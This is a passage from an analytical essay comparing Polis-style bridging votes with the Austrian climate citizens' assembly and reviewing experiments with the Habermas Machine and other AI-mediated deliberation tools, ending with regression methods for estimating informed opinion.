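| Promote vegetarian and vegan diets | Divisive | In part, unanimously; it wanted people to eat two thirds less meat, mainly through incentives |

Some of the Polis voters' proposals very closely matched the assembly's. The voters wanted misshapen vegetables to compete on equal terms, and the assembly wanted to make shops buy and sell them. On repairs, both wanted longer warranties so that manufacturers would have to make products that last.

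In other cases, the vote and the assembly agreed only on the aim. Nearly everyone can support reducing food waste, but the assembly turned this aim into a ban on destroying food. One member objected that farmers sometimes have good reasons, such as bad weather, to destroy a crop instead of harvesting it. A government with only the Polis result would have known that people disliked waste, but not whether they would accept a ban.

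The results on speed limits are hard to compare without the wording of the Polis statements. The assembly recommended 90 km/h on rural roads, 50 km/h on main streets in towns and 30 km/h on side streets, but left out motorways. Paice and Rausch list "speed limits" as a divisive theme without giving the statements behind it. If the Polis voters disagreed mostly about motorways, the assembly did not address the most contested part of the subject, and the two results conflict less than they seem to.

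Judging by the table, the Polis labels did not help predict what the assembly would adopt. Every divisive proposal has at least a partial counterpart in the recommendations, while three of the nine consensus proposals have no specific counterpart. But the table cannot measure how accurate Polis was, for two reasons. First, the 93 recommendations cover almost all of climate policy, so most climate proposals would match one of them at least partly. Second, the assembly adopted every recommendation that reached its final vote, so anyone who predicted "yes" each time would have been right without looking at any Polis votes.

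A better test would use the proposals that the assembly dropped or weakened. The working groups wrote roughly 100 statements for Polis in April, and the final report shows what they recommended in June. A researcher could check whether the statements that disappeared had low bridging scores. The Computational Democracy Project's *The Klimarat in Austria* links to open data for all five conversations, including the votes needed for this check.

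### Bridging against a plain majority

Paice and Rausch give percentages for individual statements only for the housing conversation. There, Polis put 357 people in group A, which was more sceptical, and 904 in group B. Several of the statements that best distinguished the groups had come from the assembly.

One of these statements called for owners to renovate buildings in poor energy condition or face penalties, and 78 percent of group A disagreed with it. The assembly still unanimously recommended an energy rating for all buildings that would require owners to renovate, with a special tax on the rental income of landlords who did not.

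Another statement was that replacing old heating systems with renewable ones should be compulsory. In group B, 64 percent agreed, while 72 percent of group A disagreed. At most 28 percent of group A can have agreed, so the statement's group-informed consensus score was at most about 0.28 × 0.64 = 0.18. The assembly was more cautious, recommending that heat pumps be compulsory only above a certain level of energy use and only where local conditions allow.

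That exception addresses a complaint from group A, 71 percent of whom agreed that old houses often cannot switch to renewable energy. The working group may have learned this from Polis, from the scientists, or from members who lived in old houses.

A simple majority count would have treated some of these statements differently. One said the voter was willing to accept radical climate measures that would change their way of life. In group B, 76 percent agreed, and in group A, 71 percent disagreed. If everyone in both groups had voted on it, at least 54 percent would have agreed overall, because group B was much larger, but a bridging rule would have ranked the statement low. The assembly sided with the majority, unanimously passing a housing recommendation that asks people to be willing to give up accustomed comforts.

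The same pattern probably held in the other conversations, since the larger group favoured climate action in all five. The assembly's recommendations resemble the views of the Polis majority more than the common ground between the two groups, so in this case bridging seems to have been a worse guide to its conclusions than counting votes would have been.

The Polis majority may have matched the assembly only because both contained a high proportion of people who were worried about the climate, so the match does not show that a plain count is generally better. If the voters had been a random sample of Austrians, the sceptical group might have been much larger and the majority might have gone the other way on some statements. Bridging is less sensitive to this problem because its formula ignores group size.

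### How the remit and the voting rule produced agreement

The assembly's task settled in advance one of the main disputes on Polis, whether Austria should become climate-neutral by 2040. Its members had to work out only how the country could do so. Polis voters saw the same goal, and were asked for ideas for reaching it in the invitation to the transport conversation, reproduced on the web page *Mobilität*. But voters who rejected the goal could still disagree with every measure that served it.

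The rule for adopting recommendations reinforced the difference. At the final vote, members could agree, raise a minor objection or raise a serious one. A recommendation passed unless it drew ten or more serious objections. Members could raise a serious objection only if they thought the measure conflicted with the 2040 goal or with the assembly's "impact manifesto", and they had to give reasons. The manifesto, which members had written on their first weekend, called for practical, effective and socially just proposals.

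Suppose 30 of 75 members dislike lower speed limits because their drive to work would take longer. None of them thinks that lower limits would be unfair or would make climate neutrality harder to reach, so they have no grounds for a serious objection and the recommendation passes unanimously. If the same 75 people voted on Polis, 40 percent would disagree and the statement could easily count as divisive. Nobody has changed their mind. The results differ only because members are asked in the assembly whether they have a serious objection, and on Polis whether they agree.

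The objections to the speed limits fit this explanation, since all five came from members who wanted stricter ones. Three wanted 110 km/h on motorways, and two wanted 100 km/h on motorways and 30 km/h throughout towns. On Polis, the dispute over speed limits presumably included many people who wanted no new limits. The assembly either had few such members or gave them no way to register their opposition as a serious objection.

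The final report gives vote results for 87 recommendations across all five topics. Eighty passed unanimously. The other seven drew 14 serious objections, nine of them from members who wanted something stricter or more effective. For example, two members wanted to abolish the tax allowance for commuters instead of redesigning it. The objections from the other direction were mild. One member thought that 2027 was too early to stop registering new cars with combustion engines and that 2030 was more realistic.

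The rule was also demanding because ten of the roughly 75 members at the last weekend, or about 13 percent, could have blocked any recommendation. A simple majority vote would have allowed recommendations to pass with far more opposition. The assembly's agreement therefore shows that hardly anyone thought a measure would fail the climate or treat people unfairly, but not how many would have chosen the measure for its own sake.

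Political opponents made a harsher version of this point. Rauch alleged in *Klimarat*, a question to the climate minister from a group of members of parliament, that the assembly kept voting until it had the right result. The question relies on a magazine report, and the published voting rule doesn't support such a strong charge. But the remit and the rule did favour agreement, and the organisers had chosen both before the assembly met.

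A researcher comparing Polis with an assembly like this one could ask Polis voters the assembly's question. They would say whether a speed limit conflicted with the goal of climate neutrality or was unfair, instead of whether they agreed with it. Alternatively, the assembly's members could rate each recommendation in private, as Polis voters do. Either change would remove one explanation for the mismatch and make the effect of discussion easier to see.

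### Did the members change their minds?

The assembly's members were more worried about climate change than the public from the start. Praprotnik and colleagues surveyed members on the first, fourth and last weekends, with response rates of around 90 percent, and surveyed the public twice. On the first weekend, 59 percent of members were very worried and 37 percent were rather worried. Members were more likely than the public to hold humans responsible for climate change, and less likely to think that people need not restrict themselves or that Austria was too small to contribute much.

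These starting views probably explain some of the gap between Polis and the assembly. A lottery can produce a group that matches the public in age and income but still differs from it in opinion, especially when only 7 percent of those invited want to come. The assembly had few people like those in group A of the housing conversation, so it could more easily agree on policies that group A opposed.

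Most members did not change their position on climate change during the six months. Those who did always moved in favour of climate protection, for example by becoming more convinced that individuals must accept restrictions. Worry about climate change fell somewhat. The evaluators' interviews suggest this may be because members were relieved to be doing something about it.

These results suggest that general attitudes shifted too little to explain why the assembly adopted so many divisive policies. But the survey covered climate change in general, so opinions on particular measures could have changed much more. A member could arrive worried about the climate and opposed to car-free city centres, and leave equally worried but in favour of them. Nobody asked members to rate each policy before learning about it, as a deliberative poll would have done.

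Expert information is another possible cause. Members could consult scientists throughout, and 39 percent said at the end that they knew more about climate change than before. On the fifth weekend, the scientists worked overnight to assess whether the draft recommendations would be enough to reach the goal in time. Such assessments would tend to make proposals stricter, whatever others in the room thought.

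The assembly seems to have worked well as a discussion, though. At the end, its members gave it an average grade of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The evaluators also interviewed eight people, who praised the experience of reaching concrete results with others who thought very differently. One complained that academics and practised speakers got more attention.

A separate team from Vienna's University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences observed the meetings and interviewed participants for its *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly* (2022). According to ecolecon.eu's *Climate assemblies*, the scientific evaluation found that the assembly gave members a safe space for serious conversation and helped them develop strong recommendations. So there is little reason to blame the mismatch with Polis on a badly run assembly.

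### The vote was part of the assembly

The Austrian case can't show whether Polis could have replaced the assembly, because the two weren't run separately and each influenced the other. The assembly's members wrote the opening statements on Polis, so many of the proposals there were bound to resemble what the assembly later recommended. The members also saw the Polis results before they finished their work and could adopt ideas that had done well.

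The organisers also put the word "Klimarat" in front of the assembly's statements, so voters could see where they came from. Paice and Rausch concede that this introduced a bias, because people may have voted according to whether they liked the assembly. The label could have made a statement's content look more divisive than it was. For instance, a voter who saw the assembly as a Green party project might have rejected its proposal on empty houses without objecting to the proposal itself.

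Members invited friends to vote on the assembly's ideas, but the public had added so many statements that some people had to vote on hundreds before reaching them. To fix this in time for a national radio programme, the organisers used a Polis function meant for demographic questions to move the assembly's statements to the front of the queue. Paice and Rausch think this slightly distorted the opinion groups for a while. The organisers also switched from light to strict moderation partway through because of duplicate statements.

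Anyone in Austria could vote, and the organisers collected no demographic data. In a reply published by the Austrian Parliament (2022), the climate minister called the survey completely anonymous. Web statistics recorded 6,267 users. About 3,500 of them, more than half, were in Vienna, where only about a fifth of Austrians live.

The Computational Democracy Project checked the votes and found no sign that bots or coordinated groups had biased them. But the voters were volunteers, who can be unrepresentative even without manipulation. Praprotnik and colleagues report that 44 percent of the public had not heard of the assembly by the time it ended, despite the front-page story and other coverage. Most of those people presumably had not heard about the vote either.

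These flaws don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. Sharing statements and results should have made Polis and the assembly more alike, as should the large number of climate supporters among the voters. The label on the assembly's statements could have made the two look less alike. The influences that favored similarity weaken the agreement on consensus proposals as evidence for Polis. The conflict over divisive proposals is harder to dismiss, because it remained despite several influences that should have reduced it. But the remit and voting rule can explain much of that conflict, so it isn't strong evidence that discussion made the difference.

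The organisers could have run a cleaner test with the same effort. They could have had outsiders write the opening statements and kept the results from assembly members until after the final vote. A random sample of Austrians could then have rated the same statements in an ordinary poll, which would have shown how much of the mismatch came from relying on volunteers. However, the assembly would not have heard from the public, which was the reason for using Polis.

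### What the members made of Polis

The evaluation report, as quoted by Paice and Rausch, found that the members it interviewed judged the Polis exercise "exclusively critically", although they praised the idea of involving the public. The facilitators gathered similar complaints from the working groups.

Lack of time was one cause. On the fifth weekend, the groups had 3 hours and 50 minutes to take in both the Polis summaries and the scientists' comments. Many gave priority to the scientists' comments and barely looked at the votes. Some members apparently felt that after five weekends they knew much more about the subject than the public did, and so had little to learn from the public.

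Others doubted whether the votes meant anything, because they couldn't tell how representative the voters were and the group in favour of climate action looked too large to reflect the country. The final report also warns readers not to confuse the Polis results with a representative survey.

Paice and Rausch reply that the opinion groups really exist in Austrian society, whatever their true sizes. This is a reasonable defence of Polis as a map of disagreement, but a weaker defence of any list of consensus statements, because volunteers can also hold different views from the rest of their group. The sceptics who spent an hour voting on an assembly's website, for example, may have been more open to climate policy than those who stayed away.

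Some groups did find the results useful. Members could see how much resistance a proposal was likely to meet, and several groups were reassured that the public had suggested ideas more radical than their own. One group turned a cluster of new ideas from Polis into a recommendation. One known case is a small result from around 5,000 public ideas and 93 recommendations, though there may have been smaller influences that nobody recorded.

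The facilitators conclude that it might have been better to run Polis much earlier. The members could have used it to learn what divided the country before settling on their own proposals, and the scientists could have prepared their talks accordingly. Paice and Rausch also regret that the final report did not show how the assembly had dealt with the concerns of the sceptical groups. They had hoped the recommendations could represent the whole of Austria.

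The sceptics' opposition did matter once the recommendations reached the politicians. *Proposals on climate policy in Austria* (2022) summarises the environment ministry's 130-page response of November 2022. The ministry said that progress on repairable products was well under way in the European Union, and that the government wanted to ban the destruction of new goods. Both ideas had been popular on Polis. The ministry did not plan to ban advertising for climate-damaging products, one of the divisive proposals.

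Broad support on Polis might therefore be a better guide to what a government will accept than to what an assembly will recommend. The evidence is thin, because the ministry thought that the climate commission, another divisive proposal, could become a reality. It also rejected some ideas for legal reasons that had little to do with public opinion. For example, it considered the end of new combustion-engine cars in 2027 impossible under European law.

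### Other pairings of votes and deliberation

Few other projects compare bridging with a mini-public, even when they combine a large vote with a small discussion. Itten and Mouter (2022) studied a Dutch project on climate policy that combined mass online participation with a citizens' panel. The online part used participatory value evaluation, in which people choose a package of policies within a fixed limit and see its estimated effects. This method does not identify statements that opposing groups share.

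The Dutch method is closer to an informed vote without discussion. Its participants have to make trade-offs, whereas a Polis voter can agree with cheaper trains, subsidised renovation and lower energy bills without considering how to pay for them all. If a Dutch crowd and a citizens' panel reached the same conclusions, the information and the trade-offs could explain the match, so it would provide little evidence about bridging.

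In the United Kingdom, a review compared the conclusions of 30 climate mini-publics with opinion polls rather than bridging votes. The Austrian experience suggests that such comparisons can be hard to interpret. Members of a mini-public may support stronger climate measures than poll respondents do because they have learned and discussed more, or because their task was to find ways of meeting a climate target. Separating these explanations would require a poll that gave respondents the same task.

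A 2025 field study by Yang and Bachmann covers two projects that combined voting with face-to-face discussion. One was Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, where residents chosen by lottery decide which cultural projects to fund. The researchers used participants' votes to form discussion groups, which could bring together people with either similar or different preferences. They also used a voting rule, the Method of Equal Shares, to help allocate the money.

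Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 francs to distribute, so each controls 1,000 francs. Twenty supporters of a jazz festival that costs 20,000 francs can fund it even if the other 80 residents dislike it. A bridging rule would rank the festival low unless its supporters were spread across the opinion groups.

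The other project was vTaiwan, the civic network that organised the Uber consultation in 2015. The researchers there mapped where participants agreed and differed, and tracked how their opinions changed during the discussion. The Taiwanese work is closer to bridging than the Swiss work. In both projects, though, the votes supported a discussion among the people who cast them, so neither tested whether a vote by strangers would have reached the same result without any discussion.

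## What does the Habermas Machine add to a count of initial opinions?

In Austria, the voters and the assembly's members were mostly different people, and each process influenced the other. Experiments with the Habermas Machine allow a cleaner comparison because the same people give their opinions before and after responding to a collective draft. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They collected their data in 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind language model, so the results show what AI much weaker than today's could do.

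### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants worked in groups of about five and answered three questions in an hour. For each question, every member had five minutes to write an opinion in private. Opinions averaged 65 words, and most included reasons. One language model then drafted 16 candidate statements, and a smaller one, called the reward model, predicted how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice rule called the Schulze method picked a winner from these predicted rankings.

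The machine repeated these steps to produce several statements. The members ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule picked the one that went forward.

The reward model learned from rankings that people had given in earlier rounds. If *a* and *b* are its scores for how much a person will like statements A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

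Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

The predictions form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, much like the table of votes in Polis. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers this table instead of asking people to fill it in. Polis replaces a missing vote with the average of other people's votes, while the reward model predicts from the person's own paragraph. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election increased support for the statements more than any other part of the system did. They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English.

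Up to this point, no participant has responded to another or had a reason to reconsider their opinion. The first half of the process therefore aggregates opinions, although it produces a paragraph instead of a ranked list.

### The machine's voting rule follows the majority

The Schulze method compares candidate statements two at a time, and a statement that beats each of the others wins. If none does, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between statements. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one language model has written them all.

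But a statement that more than half the group ranks first will always win, however much the others dislike it. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and two want to keep it at 18. The machine drafts three statements, one supporting 16 for all elections, one supporting a compromise of 16 for local elections only, and one supporting 18 for all elections. The three supporters of a lower voting age rank the statements in that order, and the two opponents rank them in reverse. The statement supporting 16 for all elections beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins.

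Polis's formula would favor the local compromise if everyone could agree to it. The compromise would then have a group-informed consensus score of 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.60, while voting at 16 in all elections would score 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20 because neither opponent agrees with it. The Habermas Machine's voting rule does less to protect a minority than Polis's formula does.

In real groups, however, the members of a majority often prefer different drafts, and then the minority's rankings can decide which draft wins. The first model also writes its drafts from everyone's opinions, including the minority's. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the minority's influence in the 2024 experiments is an average, which does not protect any particular minority. It proposes a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they most dislike.

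### What one round of critique added

In the second half of the process, the members privately criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it using the original opinions and the critiques. Across three cohorts totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement in 68, 64 and 66 percent of cases.

Participants might have preferred the revised statement only because they saw it last or had put work into it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues asked another 245 people to write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

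Critiques also gave the minority more influence. The researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between "No, I disagree" and "Yes, I agree". They then estimated how much weight the group statement gave to each side. In simplified form, the calculation is:

statement's position = (1 − *w*) × majority's position + *w* × minority's position

If the majority is at 0.8, the minority at 0.2 and the statement at 0.56, the minority's weight *w* is 0.4. In the experiments, minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. It probably rose because the initial statements suited the majority, so more of the objections came from the minority. The measure is rough, since a text's position on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation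 in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed.

So one round of critique added information that the first opinions lacked. A disagree vote on Polis does not show which part of a statement the voter objects to, or what change would lead the voter to agree. But participants may have preferred the revised text because it described their existing opinions better, so their preference does not show that anyone's opinion had changed.

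The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator and wrote statements, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative than the human ones, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions and no better at including the minority view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with professional facilitators.

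### Did opinions change?

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the whole session, on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The main measure was group agreement, the percentage of a group on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side. If four people in a group of five agree and one disagrees, group agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. It rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts.

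An average rise of eight points in group agreement is modest. When one person in a group of five crosses from the minority to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups would produce the same average. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Most opinions also seem to have stayed the same. In 60 percent of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and in 30 percent they said it had moved closer to the group's.

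Group agreement does not show which side a group favours. A group that moves from 3–2 in favour to 3–2 against has reversed its conclusion, but its group agreement is 20 points both times. In the study, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the initial minority in 20 to 26 percent. A count of first opinions would therefore usually have identified the side that finished ahead, while understating its lead.

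The drift towards the majority resembles Sunstein's law of group polarisation, which the analysis of 21 deliberative polls did not support. Participants in those polls had briefing materials, experts and moderators, which the machine's groups lacked. Many of the statements the machine's groups read also leaned towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no link. They conclude that people responded to the content of the statements, not to how often they saw the majority's view.

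### The people who only read each other's opinions

Another cohort of 372 people, in 75 groups, wrote opinions on similar questions and then read and rated each other's. They saw no group statements and wrote no critiques. Their group agreement fell by half a point (95 percent confidence interval about −3 to +2 points, calculated from the study's standard error). The difference from the groups that used the machine is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), although the researchers recruited this cohort separately.

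This cohort is the nearest experimental relative of Polis voting, because its members judged strangers' views and could not reply. There are several differences:

- Each group had about five people, whereas a Polis conversation can have thousands.
- People read paragraphs that usually gave reasons, whereas most Polis statements are a single short claim.
- Polis sorts voters into opinion groups and can show them which statements both sides support. These participants saw no such map.

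Paragraphs with reasons should be more persuasive than bare claims. If reading such paragraphs did not bring people together, voting on Polis statements probably doesn't either, and a Polis result is best understood as a record of first opinions. This is less certain because Polis voters see a much wider range of views than four paragraphs can contain, and learning that opponents share some of their opinions might have its own effect. The Habermas Machine result is also a net figure, so people could have changed sides in ways that cancelled out. It does not test bridging, since nobody compared the machine's statement with the opinion that both sides rated best.

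The machine's groups had a common statement and a round of critique, both of which this cohort lacked, so either or both could explain why opinions converged. The experiment with human mediators had no critiques, but opinions still converged about as much as with the machine in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. Reading a well-written account of common ground may therefore be enough to move some people. However, this analysis was exploratory and covered only selected rounds, and groups that preferred the human's statement may have been easier to bring together anyway.

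If the explanation is right, Polis might benefit from a step that would be easy to add. After the vote, a language model could draft a paragraph of common ground from the statements and the reasons behind them, and participants could read it and vote again.

### An online assembly of 200 people

Most participants were volunteers from a crowdsourcing site. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online in April and May 2023 for three weekly one-hour sessions. Every small group considered the same nine questions, so researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

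The researchers found some evidence of this on five questions. The table shows the share of participants on the "agree" side of the scale, which leaves out neutral answers.

| Position | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 | +8 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 | +15 |
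| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39 | 51 | +12 |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings could have been due to chance.

A count of first opinions would have put the five positions in the right order, but its estimates of their support would have been off by 11 points on average. It would also have missed the final majorities for national pride and easier asylum entry, which both started below 50 percent. The asylum majority is uncertain, because a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points. The first count would have shown a majority for reducing prison numbers, but not how large that majority could become.

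These figures make the first count look more accurate about order and less accurate about level than it was, because they cover only the questions where opinion moved most clearly in one direction. The analysis was also exploratory, so it didn't test a prediction made in advance. With nine questions, chance can easily produce a shift that looks significant. The changes on prisons and asylum would still be significant after a correction for this (p < 0.001 for each), but the evidence on the other three is weaker. No control group answered the same questions twice without using the machine.

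A slant in the machine's statements could also have pushed every group in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and found no reliable link. This test can detect a slant that varies between groups, but it could miss one that all the statements share.

The assembly had no experts, briefing papers or conversation. In the experiments on information and discussion, hearing and questioning experts in person seemed a likely reason for large changes of opinion. In the assembly, two hundred people moved by 12 to 15 points on prisons and asylum after reading and criticising a few paragraphs that drew on their own group's opinions. If those shifts are real, experts are not the only possible cause of large changes.

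### Is this deliberation?

The absence of experts is also an objection to the machine. It does not check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs can endorse a mistaken statement. The 2024 paper acknowledges this. In their 2026 paper, first presented at a workshop in April 2025, Tessler and colleagues say they deliberately set aside the quality of information to focus on combining opinions fairly. They suggest giving the model a set of vetted documents, or having an AI assistant help each person learn about the issue beforehand. They also warn that one-to-one coaching could become manipulation. The 2024 experiments used neither method, so their results are a poor guide to what an informed assembly would conclude.

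Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. In Sætra's view, friction between people helps them understand each other's values, and a process without it risks becoming a "consensus machine". The Habermas Machine study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust their opponents. Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and Sætra suspects that people examine a text less critically if they think its author is neutral.

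The 2026 paper accepts that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent, but argues that privacy makes people freer to say what they really think. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The paper argues that whether a good proposal requires personal contact is an open empirical question. The 2024 experiments could not answer it because none included groups whose members discussed the same questions directly with each other. Direct discussion might have moved opinions further, or in another direction.

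Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticizes the machine's purpose more broadly. Its process always produces a group statement and cannot end with the finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. The machine takes preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. Participants also had no say over the agenda, because a language model wrote the questions and the researchers filtered them. Polis does better on agenda-setting because participants can add their own statements.

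Some of this criticism goes too far. The charge that the machine adds up satisfaction in a utilitarian way fits a 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 version, which combines rankings. Preferences did change, even though the machine was trained only for endorsement. A group statement can also record a dispute, and the 2026 paper gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". But the machine selects for endorsement, so it will produce such a statement only if people rank it above one that leaves the dispute out.

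The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose own work can be used to object to it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, uses Habermas's theory to argue that an AI generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's worry as a conflict between optimising for consensus and people's communicative autonomy. Palomo Hernández gives a similar but more detailed reading of Habermas. On this reading, people in a discussion must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their will, but the discussion does not have to end in agreement, and Habermas calls consensus "unattainable".

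The objection matters here because a search for the most acceptable wording can succeed without reasons changing anyone's mind. Vague wording does not seem to explain the machine's success, since outside raters in the 2024 study found its statements clearer than those of the human mediators. But people might endorse a clear compromise because it is the least bad draft on offer, or because it summarises the group fairly.

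The 2026 paper replies that "common ground" means propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, not necessarily ones they believe. The statements are material for further discussion, not binding decisions. This answers the charge that the machine forces people into a false consensus, but if people can endorse a statement without believing it, high endorsement is not evidence of considered opinion. The ratings before and after the session are better evidence, and they show a much smaller effect.

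Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, reject the wider hope that technology can fix deliberation. Zaghouani is more optimistic and proposes letting participants trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, challenge a clause that misrepresents them and vote on the final text. That would give people some of the control they have in a conversation, where they can correct someone who misunderstands them.

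### Could it handle as many people as a vote?

In the 2024 experiments, the machine never combined more than five opinions into one statement, while Polis can combine the votes of thousands. The 2026 paper suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into one. Participants could inspect the statement at every stage, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

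Combining opinions in stages could let a minority view win, a risk that a direct vote avoids. Suppose 1,000 people are split into ten clusters of ten tables, with ten people at each table, and the majority gets its way at every stage. A view could then win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is only 216 people. This is a worst case, because the machine's statements usually give minorities some weight, but the result would still need checking against a plain count. Tessler and colleagues also worry that statements for very large groups could become short and bland.

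Another limit of the Habermas Machine is the time it takes. Every participant has to write an opinion, read several drafts, criticise one and come back to a revised set, while *Polis* users only have to click. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes removing this burden by having AI agents deliberate in people's place. The machine also depends on honest answers, and someone who learns how it responds could exaggerate a position to move the group's statement towards it.

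### Later experiments with newer models

In the 2024 study, the specially trained Chinchilla models did better as mediators than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only received instructions. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the method with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and varied the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50. More candidates brought no clear improvement, and a simpler method that generates several drafts and keeps the best-scoring one did better. Language models, not people, scored these statements, so the test is weak evidence of what a real group would endorse.

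Other researchers have put AI into live conversations. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with novice human mediators and with no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs, but there was only marginal evidence that it helped people reach better deals. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and the average score for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without. An AI may help people in a heated dispute but make little difference to a group that is already getting along.

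Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces. If sceptics stay away, an AI-mediated assembly will underrepresent them, which an ordinary vote might not.

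A different approach is to have AI help people think without writing their conclusions for them, as *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

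- talking to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason
- answering similar questions in writing, without AI
- watching an unrelated video

The groups then discussed the policy by text chat. A language model scored each message on an established index of discussion quality, which includes justification, respect for counter-arguments and attempts to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had answered written questions. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed at the start. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for their opponents.

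Gemma 4 31B was both the chatbot and the judge, so it may have favoured ways of expressing things that people had picked up from it. Li and colleagues found its scores reliable when they compared them with another model's scores and with human checks of 108 messages.

The timing of opinion change is more relevant to a comparison with voting. People who had used the chatbot changed their opinions after the private reflection, while people in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. The written questions covered the same topics as the chatbot and took the same time, so it may matter that the chatbot responds. The result fits the German experiment on voting rights, where people who wrote replies to a fixed script tended to become firmer in their existing views.

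A voting site could offer a seven-minute conversation with a chatbot far more easily than a moderated discussion. Before substituting the chatbot for discussion, the site's designers would need to know whether both move opinions in the same direction and by the same amount. The 2026 experiment scored how well people discussed a policy, but a better discussion can still end in a different conclusion.

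## Can considered opinion be predicted without holding the deliberation?

Even a seven-minute chatbot conversation takes up every voter's time. A quicker approach would be to collect first opinions in a vote or survey and compute how discussion would have changed them. If that worked, a government could learn roughly what a mini-public would conclude without convening one. The Habermas Machine's reward model has an easier task, because it predicts which statement people will endorse, not whether they will change their minds.

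### Informed opinion from a regression

Political scientists tried to predict considered opinion long before language models existed. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* describes the usual method. Researchers survey people to measure their political knowledge, policy preferences and characteristics such as income, gender and party. They then use a statistical model to estimate what people with the same characteristics would prefer if they knew more.

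Suppose half a town rents and half owns, and 80 percent of each half knows little about local taxes. In both halves, 30 percent of the poorly informed support a property tax, as do 60 percent of well-informed renters and 40 percent of well-informed owners. An ordinary poll would find 34 percent support. If everyone answered like the well-informed people in their own half, support would be 50 percent.

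The method's weak point is its assumption that uninformed renters would agree with informed ones if they learned more. People who follow politics may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey missed. Even so, when Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied the method to people who had also taken part in a deliberative poll, the two sets of estimates were broadly similar. On most issues the effects of knowledge largely cancelled out across respondents, so both methods implied modest changes in the totals and could easily agree. Agreement is harder to achieve on the significant minority of issues where collective opinion shifted substantially.

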